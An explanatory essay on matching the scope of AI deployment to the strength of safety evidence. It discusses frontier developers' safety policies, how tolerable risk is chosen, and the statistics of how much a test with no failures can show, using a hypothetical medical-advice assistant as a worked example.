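# Evidence-Bounded Deployment and Measurement-Bounded Governance: Matching the Scope of AI Deployment to the Strength of Safety Evidence

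## What it means to bound a deployment by evidence

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with a few outside partners, sell access to anyone who signs up, or publish the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. Before making this decision about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, developers usually test for serious dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are imperfect and sometimes inconclusive.

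*Evidence-bounded deployment* is the principle that a developer should deploy a system only as widely as the evidence of its safety supports. *Measurement-bounded governance* is the principle that no one should use a rule, threshold or certificate to claim more than available measurements can check. Neither name is an established term, and people who act on these ideas mostly describe them in other words. Both principles are about staying within what is known, but in practice they can lead to opposite results.

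### One inconclusive test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The model answers almost every written question on virology correctly, which is worrying but doesn't show that it could help a novice grow a virus. Letting novices try to make a weapon would settle the question, but nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory study with harmless organisms takes months, and its results turn out ambiguous. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described much the same problem when it rewrote its safety policy in February.

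A developer that follows evidence-bounded deployment narrows access at this point. It has not shown that the model is safe for the general public to use, so it withholds the model from the public or releases it only behind a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of concern, for hacking ability. Without waiting for a finding that the model was dangerous, OpenAI cut back its access to networks and tools and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

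Suppose a regulator who follows measurement-bounded governance receives the biology results. The regulator can't honestly certify that the model is safe or officially find that it is dangerous, because either would claim more than anyone has measured. What happens to the model then depends on who carries the burden of proof, which the principle leaves open. If the law lets officials restrict only models that tests show to be dangerous, this one goes on general release, meaning that anyone who signs up or pays can use it. If the law allows general release only after the developer has shown that the risk is acceptably low, the model is not generally released, even though the test results and the regulator's reading of them are the same.

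Who bears the burden of proof also affects what developers have reason to find out. When only proven danger counts, a company that looks less hard finds less and faces no penalty. When the developer has to show safety, it loses customers with every gap in the evidence, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, favour an approach from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which treats a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe enough.

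Nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless, so a rule that strictly required such proof would keep nearly every capable model off the market. Students and laboratory scientists would lose a useful tool because of a harm that may never have been possible. This loss is real, but it is smaller than it looks if there are options between releasing a model and banning it.

There is a decent reason for measurement-bounded governance, although it can look like a loophole from the standpoint of evidence-bounded deployment. Buyers and officials rely on certificates, and a certificate that goes beyond the tests gives them confidence they should not have. Developers apply the same restraint to their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, reserves its closest form of tracking for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build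 or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of that group, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests on the subject and researches the risk, but it has no defined level of ability in this area at which a release must wait. The rule leaves out this risk partly because it is hard to measure, which is the result that evidence-bounded deployment is meant to prevent.

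### Deployment as a matter of degree

Buhl and colleagues use "deployment" to mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and they point out that it comes in many types and degrees. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore adjust its *deployment scope*, meaning who may use the system, for which tasks, with what permissions, through which channel and for how long. Scope also includes reversibility, or how easily the developer can undo the decision, because that determines how much harm a mistake will do. The settings below are illustrations for a model with strong biological knowledge.

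| Dimension | A narrow setting | A wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few biologists whose identity and employer the developer has checked | Anyone who signs up or pays |
| Tasks | Summarising published papers | Any request, including the planning of experiments |
| Permissions | Text answers only | Running code, browsing the web, ordering supplies |
| Channel | The developer's own servers, with monitoring | Open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify |
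| Duration | A trial of four weeks | No end date |
| Reversibility | The developer can shut off access the same day | Nobody can recall the copies |

A deployment can be narrow in one row and wide in another. Ten trusted engineers may give a model unrestricted access to a company's network, while millions of people use a weaker version that can only write text. With Astra, OpenAI narrowed permissions for a model that had no outside customers. Use within the developer's own company is also a deployment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

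Some of the rows also depend on each other. Channel largely determines reversibility, because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model or make sure that the filters stay on. Evidence for one scope therefore does not automatically apply to a wider one, even if the model has not changed. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an existing model comes up for assessment again if the company wants to release its weights or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

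### The kinds of evidence

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. These automated tests are quick enough to run on every model the framework covers. But they measure the danger only indirectly, so the company can also order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model.

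*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a system can do. Without it, a model might do badly on a weapons test only because it was trained to refuse, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Even so, the company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found how to bring it out.

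A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. The matching threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so a person has to judge whether a model's test score means it has reached the threshold.

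A *safeguard* is a measure that reduces harm from a capable model, such as a misuse filter, an access check or human review of suspicious conversations. A developer can argue that a model below the threshold is unable to do the harm, but for a model above it, the developer has to show that the safeguards work against people who are trying to defeat them.

Developers report much of this in a *system card*, a document that gives a model's test results and the reasons for the release decision. Each card usually covers one release. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and assesses the overall level of risk, including whether the benefits justify it.

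A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to explain why the evidence is enough and under what conditions, whereas a system card can list test results and leave readers to judge whether they are enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model, and once progress has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The argument therefore specifies the deployment it covers and has something close to an expiry date. Safety cases for AI are still mostly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them a "north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation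 or nuclear power.

### How developers' policies join evidence to use

Frontier developers publish safety policies that link test results to safeguards. The basic rule is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluation group, found that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025 and that nine of them set capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish one. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them even during development. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules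 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels that could bring severe risk, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches the critical ones. Anthropic has moved away from the strict if-then rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps a table of thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For weapons within a novice's reach, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing filters and access controls. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams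 will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The change in Anthropic's policy is partly a case of measurement-bounded governance. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so it now asks for an argument instead of setting a fixed level of protection. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

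An if-then rule also leaves room for choice when it is unclear whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development once a model is found to be Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI had neither established nor ruled out that the model was Critical, and it paused some of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls.

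## Stating the deployment and the harm it may cause

A developer in OpenAI's position with Astra can't judge whether its evidence is good enough until it has decided what the evidence should establish. Its first step is therefore to write down the claim, before anyone runs a test. "The model is safe" isn't an adequate claim, because no test result would contradict it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The developer's claim also has to name a use, as a safety case does.

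A claim that a test could contradict has roughly this form:

*System S, used by users U for tasks K with permissions A, causes harm H at a rate below R, with confidence C, until date or event T.*

Suppose a medical-advice chatbot answers health questions from the public. Adults use it to ask about symptoms and common medicines, and it cannot prescribe or open medical records. Its developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that the current version gives a seriously harmful reply in fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations under these conditions. The claim would apply until the end of the year or the next change to the model. Without any one of these details, the claim would be untestable.

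| Part | What the developer fixes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| S, system | Model version, instructions, filters, connected software | Nobody can tell whether a result still applies after an update |
| U, users | Adults from the general public | A doctor would notice a wrong dose that a worried parent would follow, so testers can't judge how dangerous a reply is |
| K, tasks | Questions about symptoms and common medicines | Testers can raise the pass rate by adding easy questions |
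| A, permissions | Text answers only | A test of written advice gives no information about orders sent to a pharmacy |
| H, harm | Advice likely to cause death, permanent injury or a hospital stay | Two graders can read the same reply and disagree about whether it is a failure |
| R, rate | Fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations | One failure in a test neither refutes the claim nor supports it |
| C, confidence | 95% | Ten clean conversations would count as much as ten million |
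| T, end | 31 December or the next model change | The developer never has to check again |

R is a limit on the assistant's failure rate, and C is the test's confidence level. If C is 95%, an assistant whose true failure rate is R or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing. A developer can lower R or raise C independently, and either change requires more testing.

A dangerous reply hurts nobody if the person ignores it, and the developer will rarely learn what happened to the patient. Counting dangerous replies is therefore more practical than counting injuries. Safety engineers would call these replies hazardous events (events that can cause harm), whereas risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The count must also include dangerous omissions, such as a friendly answer about indigestion to someone who is describing a heart attack.

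The stated users and tasks should include those the developer doesn't want. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say that scope should include unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and they find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If the claim covers only adults and the service has no age check, some users will be children, and the claim gives no assurance about them. The system can also change, because many applications run on a model that another company owns and, as Lee and colleagues point out, may update without notice. A hospital that tested an assistant in March may be using a different model under the same name in April.

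The developer should settle all this before testing, because once the results are in, a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to decide that the failures weren't serious or that the users who encountered them weren't typical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) uses this argument to support deciding the acceptable level of risk in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers also settle their responses in advance, by sorting systems into categories of expected harm and attaching safeguards to each.

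### How much harm to tolerate

Somebody has to choose R, because no experiment can discover it. If nobody chooses it openly, the developer does so implicitly by releasing the model. The three main ways to choose are to set an absolute limit, to compare the system with what people already use, and to weigh its harms against its benefits.

The best-known absolute limit comes from aviation, where a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on aircraft certification, explains how regulators reached this number. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, but nobody could check a design against that total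 until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one per billion hours. The limit is thus based partly on a comparison with older aircraft and partly on a convenient round number. That doesn't make it a bad limit, but regulators chose it, and it isn't a natural constant that AI developers could have looked up.

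Other industries use different units. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further safety measures until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The machinery standard IEC 62061 covers control systems that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a press when a hand enters it. Its highest level requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The car standard ISO 26262 has a target, at its strictest level, of less than one failure per 100 million hours from random hardware faults that would defeat a safety goal. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices,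 has no such number. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk and can sometimes justify a remaining risk by the medical benefit.

A developer of general-purpose AI can't simply adopt one of these figures. Engineers calculate a new aircraft's crash rate from the failure rates of its parts and the backups they have designed in, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that aircraft are safe to fly because of such design decisions throughout development. AI developers have no comparable list of parts. They train a model and then find out what it can do, so they rely much more on tests. The car figure also covers only random hardware failures. A language model's errors are more like software mistakes, which recur whenever the same conditions do and which the standards address mainly through rules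 for how engineers write and check code. Exposure is also harder to compare, because one flight-hour is much like another, while a conversation with a general-purpose model may be about a recipe or an overdose.

How strict a limit is also depends on which harms it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which Koessler and colleagues point out is about the same overall. The developer of the medical assistant could do the opposite by splitting "serious harm" into wrong doses, missed emergencies and dangerous advice on self-harm, and allowing one of each a year. That would triple the tolerance without appearing to relax the limit.

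The main weakness of absolute limits is that they require an estimate of the risk. The most severe AI risks have little incident data, so these estimates rest on risk models and expert judgment. A firm limit also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them.

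### Comparing with what already exists

*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds relative to some baseline, and it is often easier to assess than the total. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) presents a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but don't know how often either one goes wrong. The true outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. Suppose the medical assistant replaces a telephone advice line whose error rate nobody measured. The developer can still give both the same questions and compare the answers. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the state of the art.

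The result depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. It quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

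A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on one more model inconvenience honest users and may protect nobody. Anthropic argues more broadly in its current policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

Judging a model by its marginal risk is a problem because the baseline moves. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If each release uses the full allowance and becomes the baseline for the next, the permitted risk after ten rounds is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although no one approved an increase of more than 10%. Alaga and Chen (2025) warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that each model can look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes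 unacceptable. The baseline can also shift suddenly. If one company drops its safeguards, it raises the baseline risk for every company that compares itself with it. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The argument that alternatives are already available is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. Even if a rival already offers an unsafe medical assistant, a second one can harm the patients who use it. Even for misuse, Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same, because attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may gain by using two models together.

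A fixed baseline keeps the accepted level of risk from rising over time, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. Anthropic also tries to limit the use of moving baselines through procedure. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own share is small. These procedures are useful checks on the reasoning, but they don't limit the total risk.

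Whichever baseline a developer picks, it should state the added risk as a number of harms as well as a percentage. Koessler and colleagues compare heart attacks with shark attacks: if deaths from each rose by 5%, the rise in heart-attack deaths would be much the worse of the two, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with.

### Weighing harm against benefit

Both kinds of limit can block a system that does more good than harm. Suppose the medical assistant gives 50 dangerous replies a year and also persuades 5,000 people to seek emergency care they would otherwise have put off. It would fail a limit of one harmful reply a year, but most people would still want it to exist.

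The second number, how many people the assistant helped, is harder to get. A grader can recognise a dangerous reply in a transcript, but counting the people helped requires estimating what they would have done without the assistant. The developer usually makes that estimate, and it profits from a high count. A total also hides the fact that the people who benefit and the people who are harmed are different people.

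Few regulators have set limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, but shipping regulators have. They worked out from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenue, should accompany each expected death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly.

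For something like the medical assistant, an absolute limit is probably the best starting point, since reviewers can check it without knowing what competitors are doing. Comparing the assistant with the service it replaces can then show whether the limit is absurdly strict or lax. If the developer wants to exceed the limit because of the benefits, it should have to argue for that openly, and someone else should judge the argument.

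### One harmful reply a year

Suppose the developer and its reviewers agree to tolerate one seriously harmful reply a year from the assistant. The tolerable rate is the tolerated number of harms divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could occur. Here, the exposure is the number of conversations in a year. For simplicity, assume that a conversation contains at most one seriously harmful reply.

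| Conversations a year | Tolerable rate | Harmful replies a year if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 50 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 5,000 |

The model is the same in every row. Suppose a test shows, with the agreed confidence, that fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations go badly wrong. That is enough for a trial in a few clinics with 20,000 conversations a year. If the developer then opens the assistant to the public and has 100 million conversations a year, the same test can't rule out nearly 5,000 harmful ones. The assistant may be good enough, but the developer doesn't know that. To keep the expected number below one a year, as in the trial, the developer would have to show that the rate is 5,000 times lower, even though the model hasn't changed. The problem is harder still if the new users ask different sorts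 of questions from the old ones.

"One a year" is an average. If harmful replies occur independently and the rate is exactly at the limit, a given year has about a 37% chance of no harmful replies, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. A second harmful reply in the same year is therefore weak evidence that the developer's claim was wrong.

Holding the yearly number fixed makes those who agreed to a small trial consider the total harm at larger scales. A constant rate of 1 in 20,000 would commit the developer to accepting 5,000 dangerous replies a year at the largest scale, a number they may never have considered. One could reasonably argue that the tolerable rate should still be the same in all three rows. Aviation's limit is per flight-hour and does not tighten when airlines add flights. From a patient's point of view, a 1 in 20,000 chance of dangerous advice is equally bad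 however many other people use the service, and the benefits grow with use as well. With a fixed yearly total, those responsible can still decide to tolerate 50 dangerous replies a year at 100 million conversations, which would bring the rate to 1 in 2 million, but they have to do so explicitly.

### Harms that a rate does not capture

A yearly average doesn't show whether harm is spread out or concentrated. Suppose two assistants each have a million conversations and average one harmful reply a year. The first gives harmful replies at random, about one a year. The second normally gives none, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a faulty update that produces 1,000 harmful replies before anyone notices. The second assistant would pass almost any test of the version in use today, but a faulty update could injure hundreds of people.

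This sort of correlated failure is a particular problem for AI because every copy of a model has the same weights. Human doctors make mistakes, but they don't all start making the same mistake at the same time. If several companies build their health services on one model, a fault in that model can affect patients at all of them, and someone who seeks a second opinion from another service may get the same wrong answer.

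Regulators in other industries set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. They agree much less about these limits than about the risk to one person, for which many use one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. This range leaves AI developers with no obvious limit to adopt, although some of it reflects differences between activities. The loosest limit is for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, and the strictest is for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

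For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, a rate per conversation is of little use to the developer. A single success is intolerable, and an attacker who finds a way past the filters can use it again, so the attempts are not independent. The harm may also come long after the conversation. Koessler and colleagues note that building a biological weapon can take several years, so a claim that counts only harm within 12 months would miss that harm. The risk also extends beyond one company's deployment. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models could double that chance, and the models might interact in ways that increase the risk further.

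Developers mostly respond by replacing the rate with a capability threshold, such as the claim that the model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. This is easier to test, but Ziosi and colleagues object that it mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects outside conditions that affect how likely it is, such as who the attackers are. The developer still has to specify the other parts of the claim. The users must include determined attackers, the system must include any software they could attach to the model, and the end date must allow for people finding better ways to use the model.

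## Calculating what a test result can show

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant runs 1,000 test conversations and the graders find no seriously harmful reply. This is a *null result*, meaning that the test did not find the harm it was looking for. The true failure rate could still be above zero, so the developer should not report it as zero. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 conversations, the limit in the developer's claim, would complete all 1,000 without a failure about 95% of the time. One that fails once in 1,000, twenty times the limit, would still do so 37% of the time. A null result from 1,000 conversations is strong evidence only against failure rates so high that the assistant would almost certainly have failed at least once.

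### The rule of three

Assume that every conversation has the same chance *p* of a seriously harmful reply and that the conversations are independent, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

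(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate that is statistically compatible with the result at the stated confidence. At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence, and it would be 4.6 for 99% and 2.3 for 90%.

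James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors this "rule of three" in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to keyhole surgery, where some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications. None of the published series that Eypasch and colleagues examined included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The upper limit was higher for smaller series because they provided less evidence, which doesn't mean the operation was more dangerous in them.

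For the medical assistant, with one harmful reply tolerated a year, the rule gives these test sizes:

| Conversations a year | Tolerable rate | Clean test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

To pass such a test reliably, an assistant needs a failure rate well below the limit. An assistant that fails once in 40,000 conversations has half the failure rate allowed for the smallest deployment, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 60,000 conversations without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The developer can make the test easier to pass by allowing one failure, but the test then requires about 95,000 conversations, or about 126,000 if two failures are allowed.

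The developer has to choose the length of the test before starting. If it plans for 60,000, sees one failure and then extends the test to 95,000, an assistant right at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing, because it gets two attempts. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the new version may contain a new fault, so the safe course is to start counting again from zero.

### From a clean test to a permitted amount of use

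The same formula can be turned round to give the amount of use that a test supports. If the failure rate is at most 3/*n*, then *U* conversations will contain at most 3*U*/*n* harmful replies on average. For this to be no more than the tolerated number *T*,

*U* ≤ *T* × *n*/3

60,000 clean conversations support 20,000 conversations with patients if the developer tolerates one harm, or a million if it tolerates 50. A developer that tolerates only one harm has to run a test three times as large as the deployment, which is difficult for a service intended for millions of users. The formula counts only clean trials before release, but careful monitoring of live use can add to them later.

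A different method gives a similar result. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that an observer with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run without failure, should give it an even chance of running without failure for the same length of time again. By the same method, after *n* clean conversations, the chance that the next *t* are all clean is *n*/(*n* + *t*). After 60,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 20,000 are all clean is 75%, and the chance that the next 100 million are all clean is less than 1 in 1,000.

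A safeguard reduces the number of clean trials a deployment needs. If a filter checks each reply before the patient sees it and blocks 90% of the seriously harmful ones, only a tenth of the failures reach patients. The same 60,000 clean trials of the unfiltered assistant then support 200,000 conversations instead of 20,000, and a deployment with 100 million conversations would need 30 million clean trials instead of 300 million.

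But the 90% needs evidence too. If the developer showed the filter 29 seriously harmful replies and it blocked all of them, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%. If the filter instead blocked 90 out of 100, it could still miss as many as 16% of harmful replies in general, and the number of conversations the evidence supports would fall from 200,000 to about 120,000. This calculation multiplies one worst case by another, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% chance of error implies, which can distort comparisons between options.

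A bigger worry is that the filter may miss exactly the replies that the assistant gets wrong. Multiplying by a tenth assumes that the filter works as well on the assistant's real failures as on the developer's samples. Software engineers once made a similar assumption, hoping that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently and could outvote each other's mistakes. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, and an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the next. Similarly, if the assistant overlooks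 an unusual drug interaction, the filter may overlook it too.

The assistant's own failures would be the best material for testing the filter, but a clean test produces none. The developer can write harmful replies by hand or provoke them from a deliberately weakened assistant, but the filter may catch either kind more easily than real failures. The developer could also test the assistant and the filter together, which avoids the assumption but again requires the full 300 million conversations.

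### How much a clean result should change a decision

The decision to release a model depends on the upper bound, but also on how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test and how bad a mistake would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) combines these factors for tests in which a developer sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm, and so may not be a neutral judge of how much testing developers need, but the mathematics is simple enough to check with a calculator.

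AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with none of them, then by the rule of three its rate of harmful replies to requests of this kind is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. An unsafe model that complies once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of complying with none of the 520, and an acceptable model that complies half as often has a 77% chance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, here 0.77. The odds that the model is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Someone who thought the two models were equally likely would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44% instead of 50%.

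Whether that is low enough depends on the costs. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when

(chance unsafe) × *L* < (chance acceptable) × 1

or, in other words, when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/*L*. Since the test multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, a clean result justifies release only if

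likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio has to be 0.01 or less. The test must shift the odds a hundredfold, and AdvBench shifted them by a factor of 1.3. Kaur's results for different rates show where tests of this kind stop being useful:

| Rate of the unsafe model | Its chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts that cut its chance of passing to 5% | Prompts for a hundredfold shift in the odds |
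|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

In the top row, an unsafe model would fail once in 100 prompts, so an inexpensive test can expose it. Kaur uses this result to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. At this rate, even one failure in 520 prompts is mildly reassuring, because the unsafe model would have failed about five times. But if the unsafe model would fail only once in 1,000 prompts, one harmful reply in 520 is stronger evidence of danger than no harmful replies would be of safety.

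The numbers in the last column depend partly on comparing each failure rate with one half as high, and models with those two rates are hard to tell apart. If the acceptable model never failed, about half as many prompts would be enough. Starting from odds of 1 to 10 that the model is unsafe, instead of even odds, also halves the number. A developer could therefore run thousands fewer prompts by claiming more confidence in its model at the outset, which is a good reason not to let it choose the prior odds alone. *L* also depends on the type of deployment. An unsafe model does less damage in a trial that the developer can stop the same day than as published weights, so weaker evidence may justify the trial.

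*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using 95% upper bounds in decisions as a way to be conservative, because this can backfire. Suppose an old assistant has had 600,000 clean test conversations and its replacement 60,000. The bounds are 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20,000, so anyone comparing only the bounds will keep the old assistant, even if doctors have good reasons to think the new one is safer. The paper recommends openly stating existing knowledge as a prior, then using the whole range of plausible rates. This seems right for choosing between two assistants. For a promise that harm will stay below a limit, the bound is still the better figure, because it doesn't depend on anyone's initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, which developers of new systems often lack.

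### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials, which are easy to overcount. To get 60,000 medical questions, test writers are likely to write a few thousand scenarios and have a program reword each one. If the assistant handles one wording of a question about chest pain correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the second conversation adds less information than the first.

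Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. Suppose the developer's 60,000 conversations consist of 2,400 scenarios, each worded 25 ways, with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is about 17,600, and the permitted use falls from 20,000 conversations to about 5,900. Kaur notes that using the effective sample size in the rule of three is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

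After a test with no failures, the developer can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every result is the same. It has to use an estimate from an earlier model that did fail or from milder errors in the same test, or assume a high correlation to be safe.

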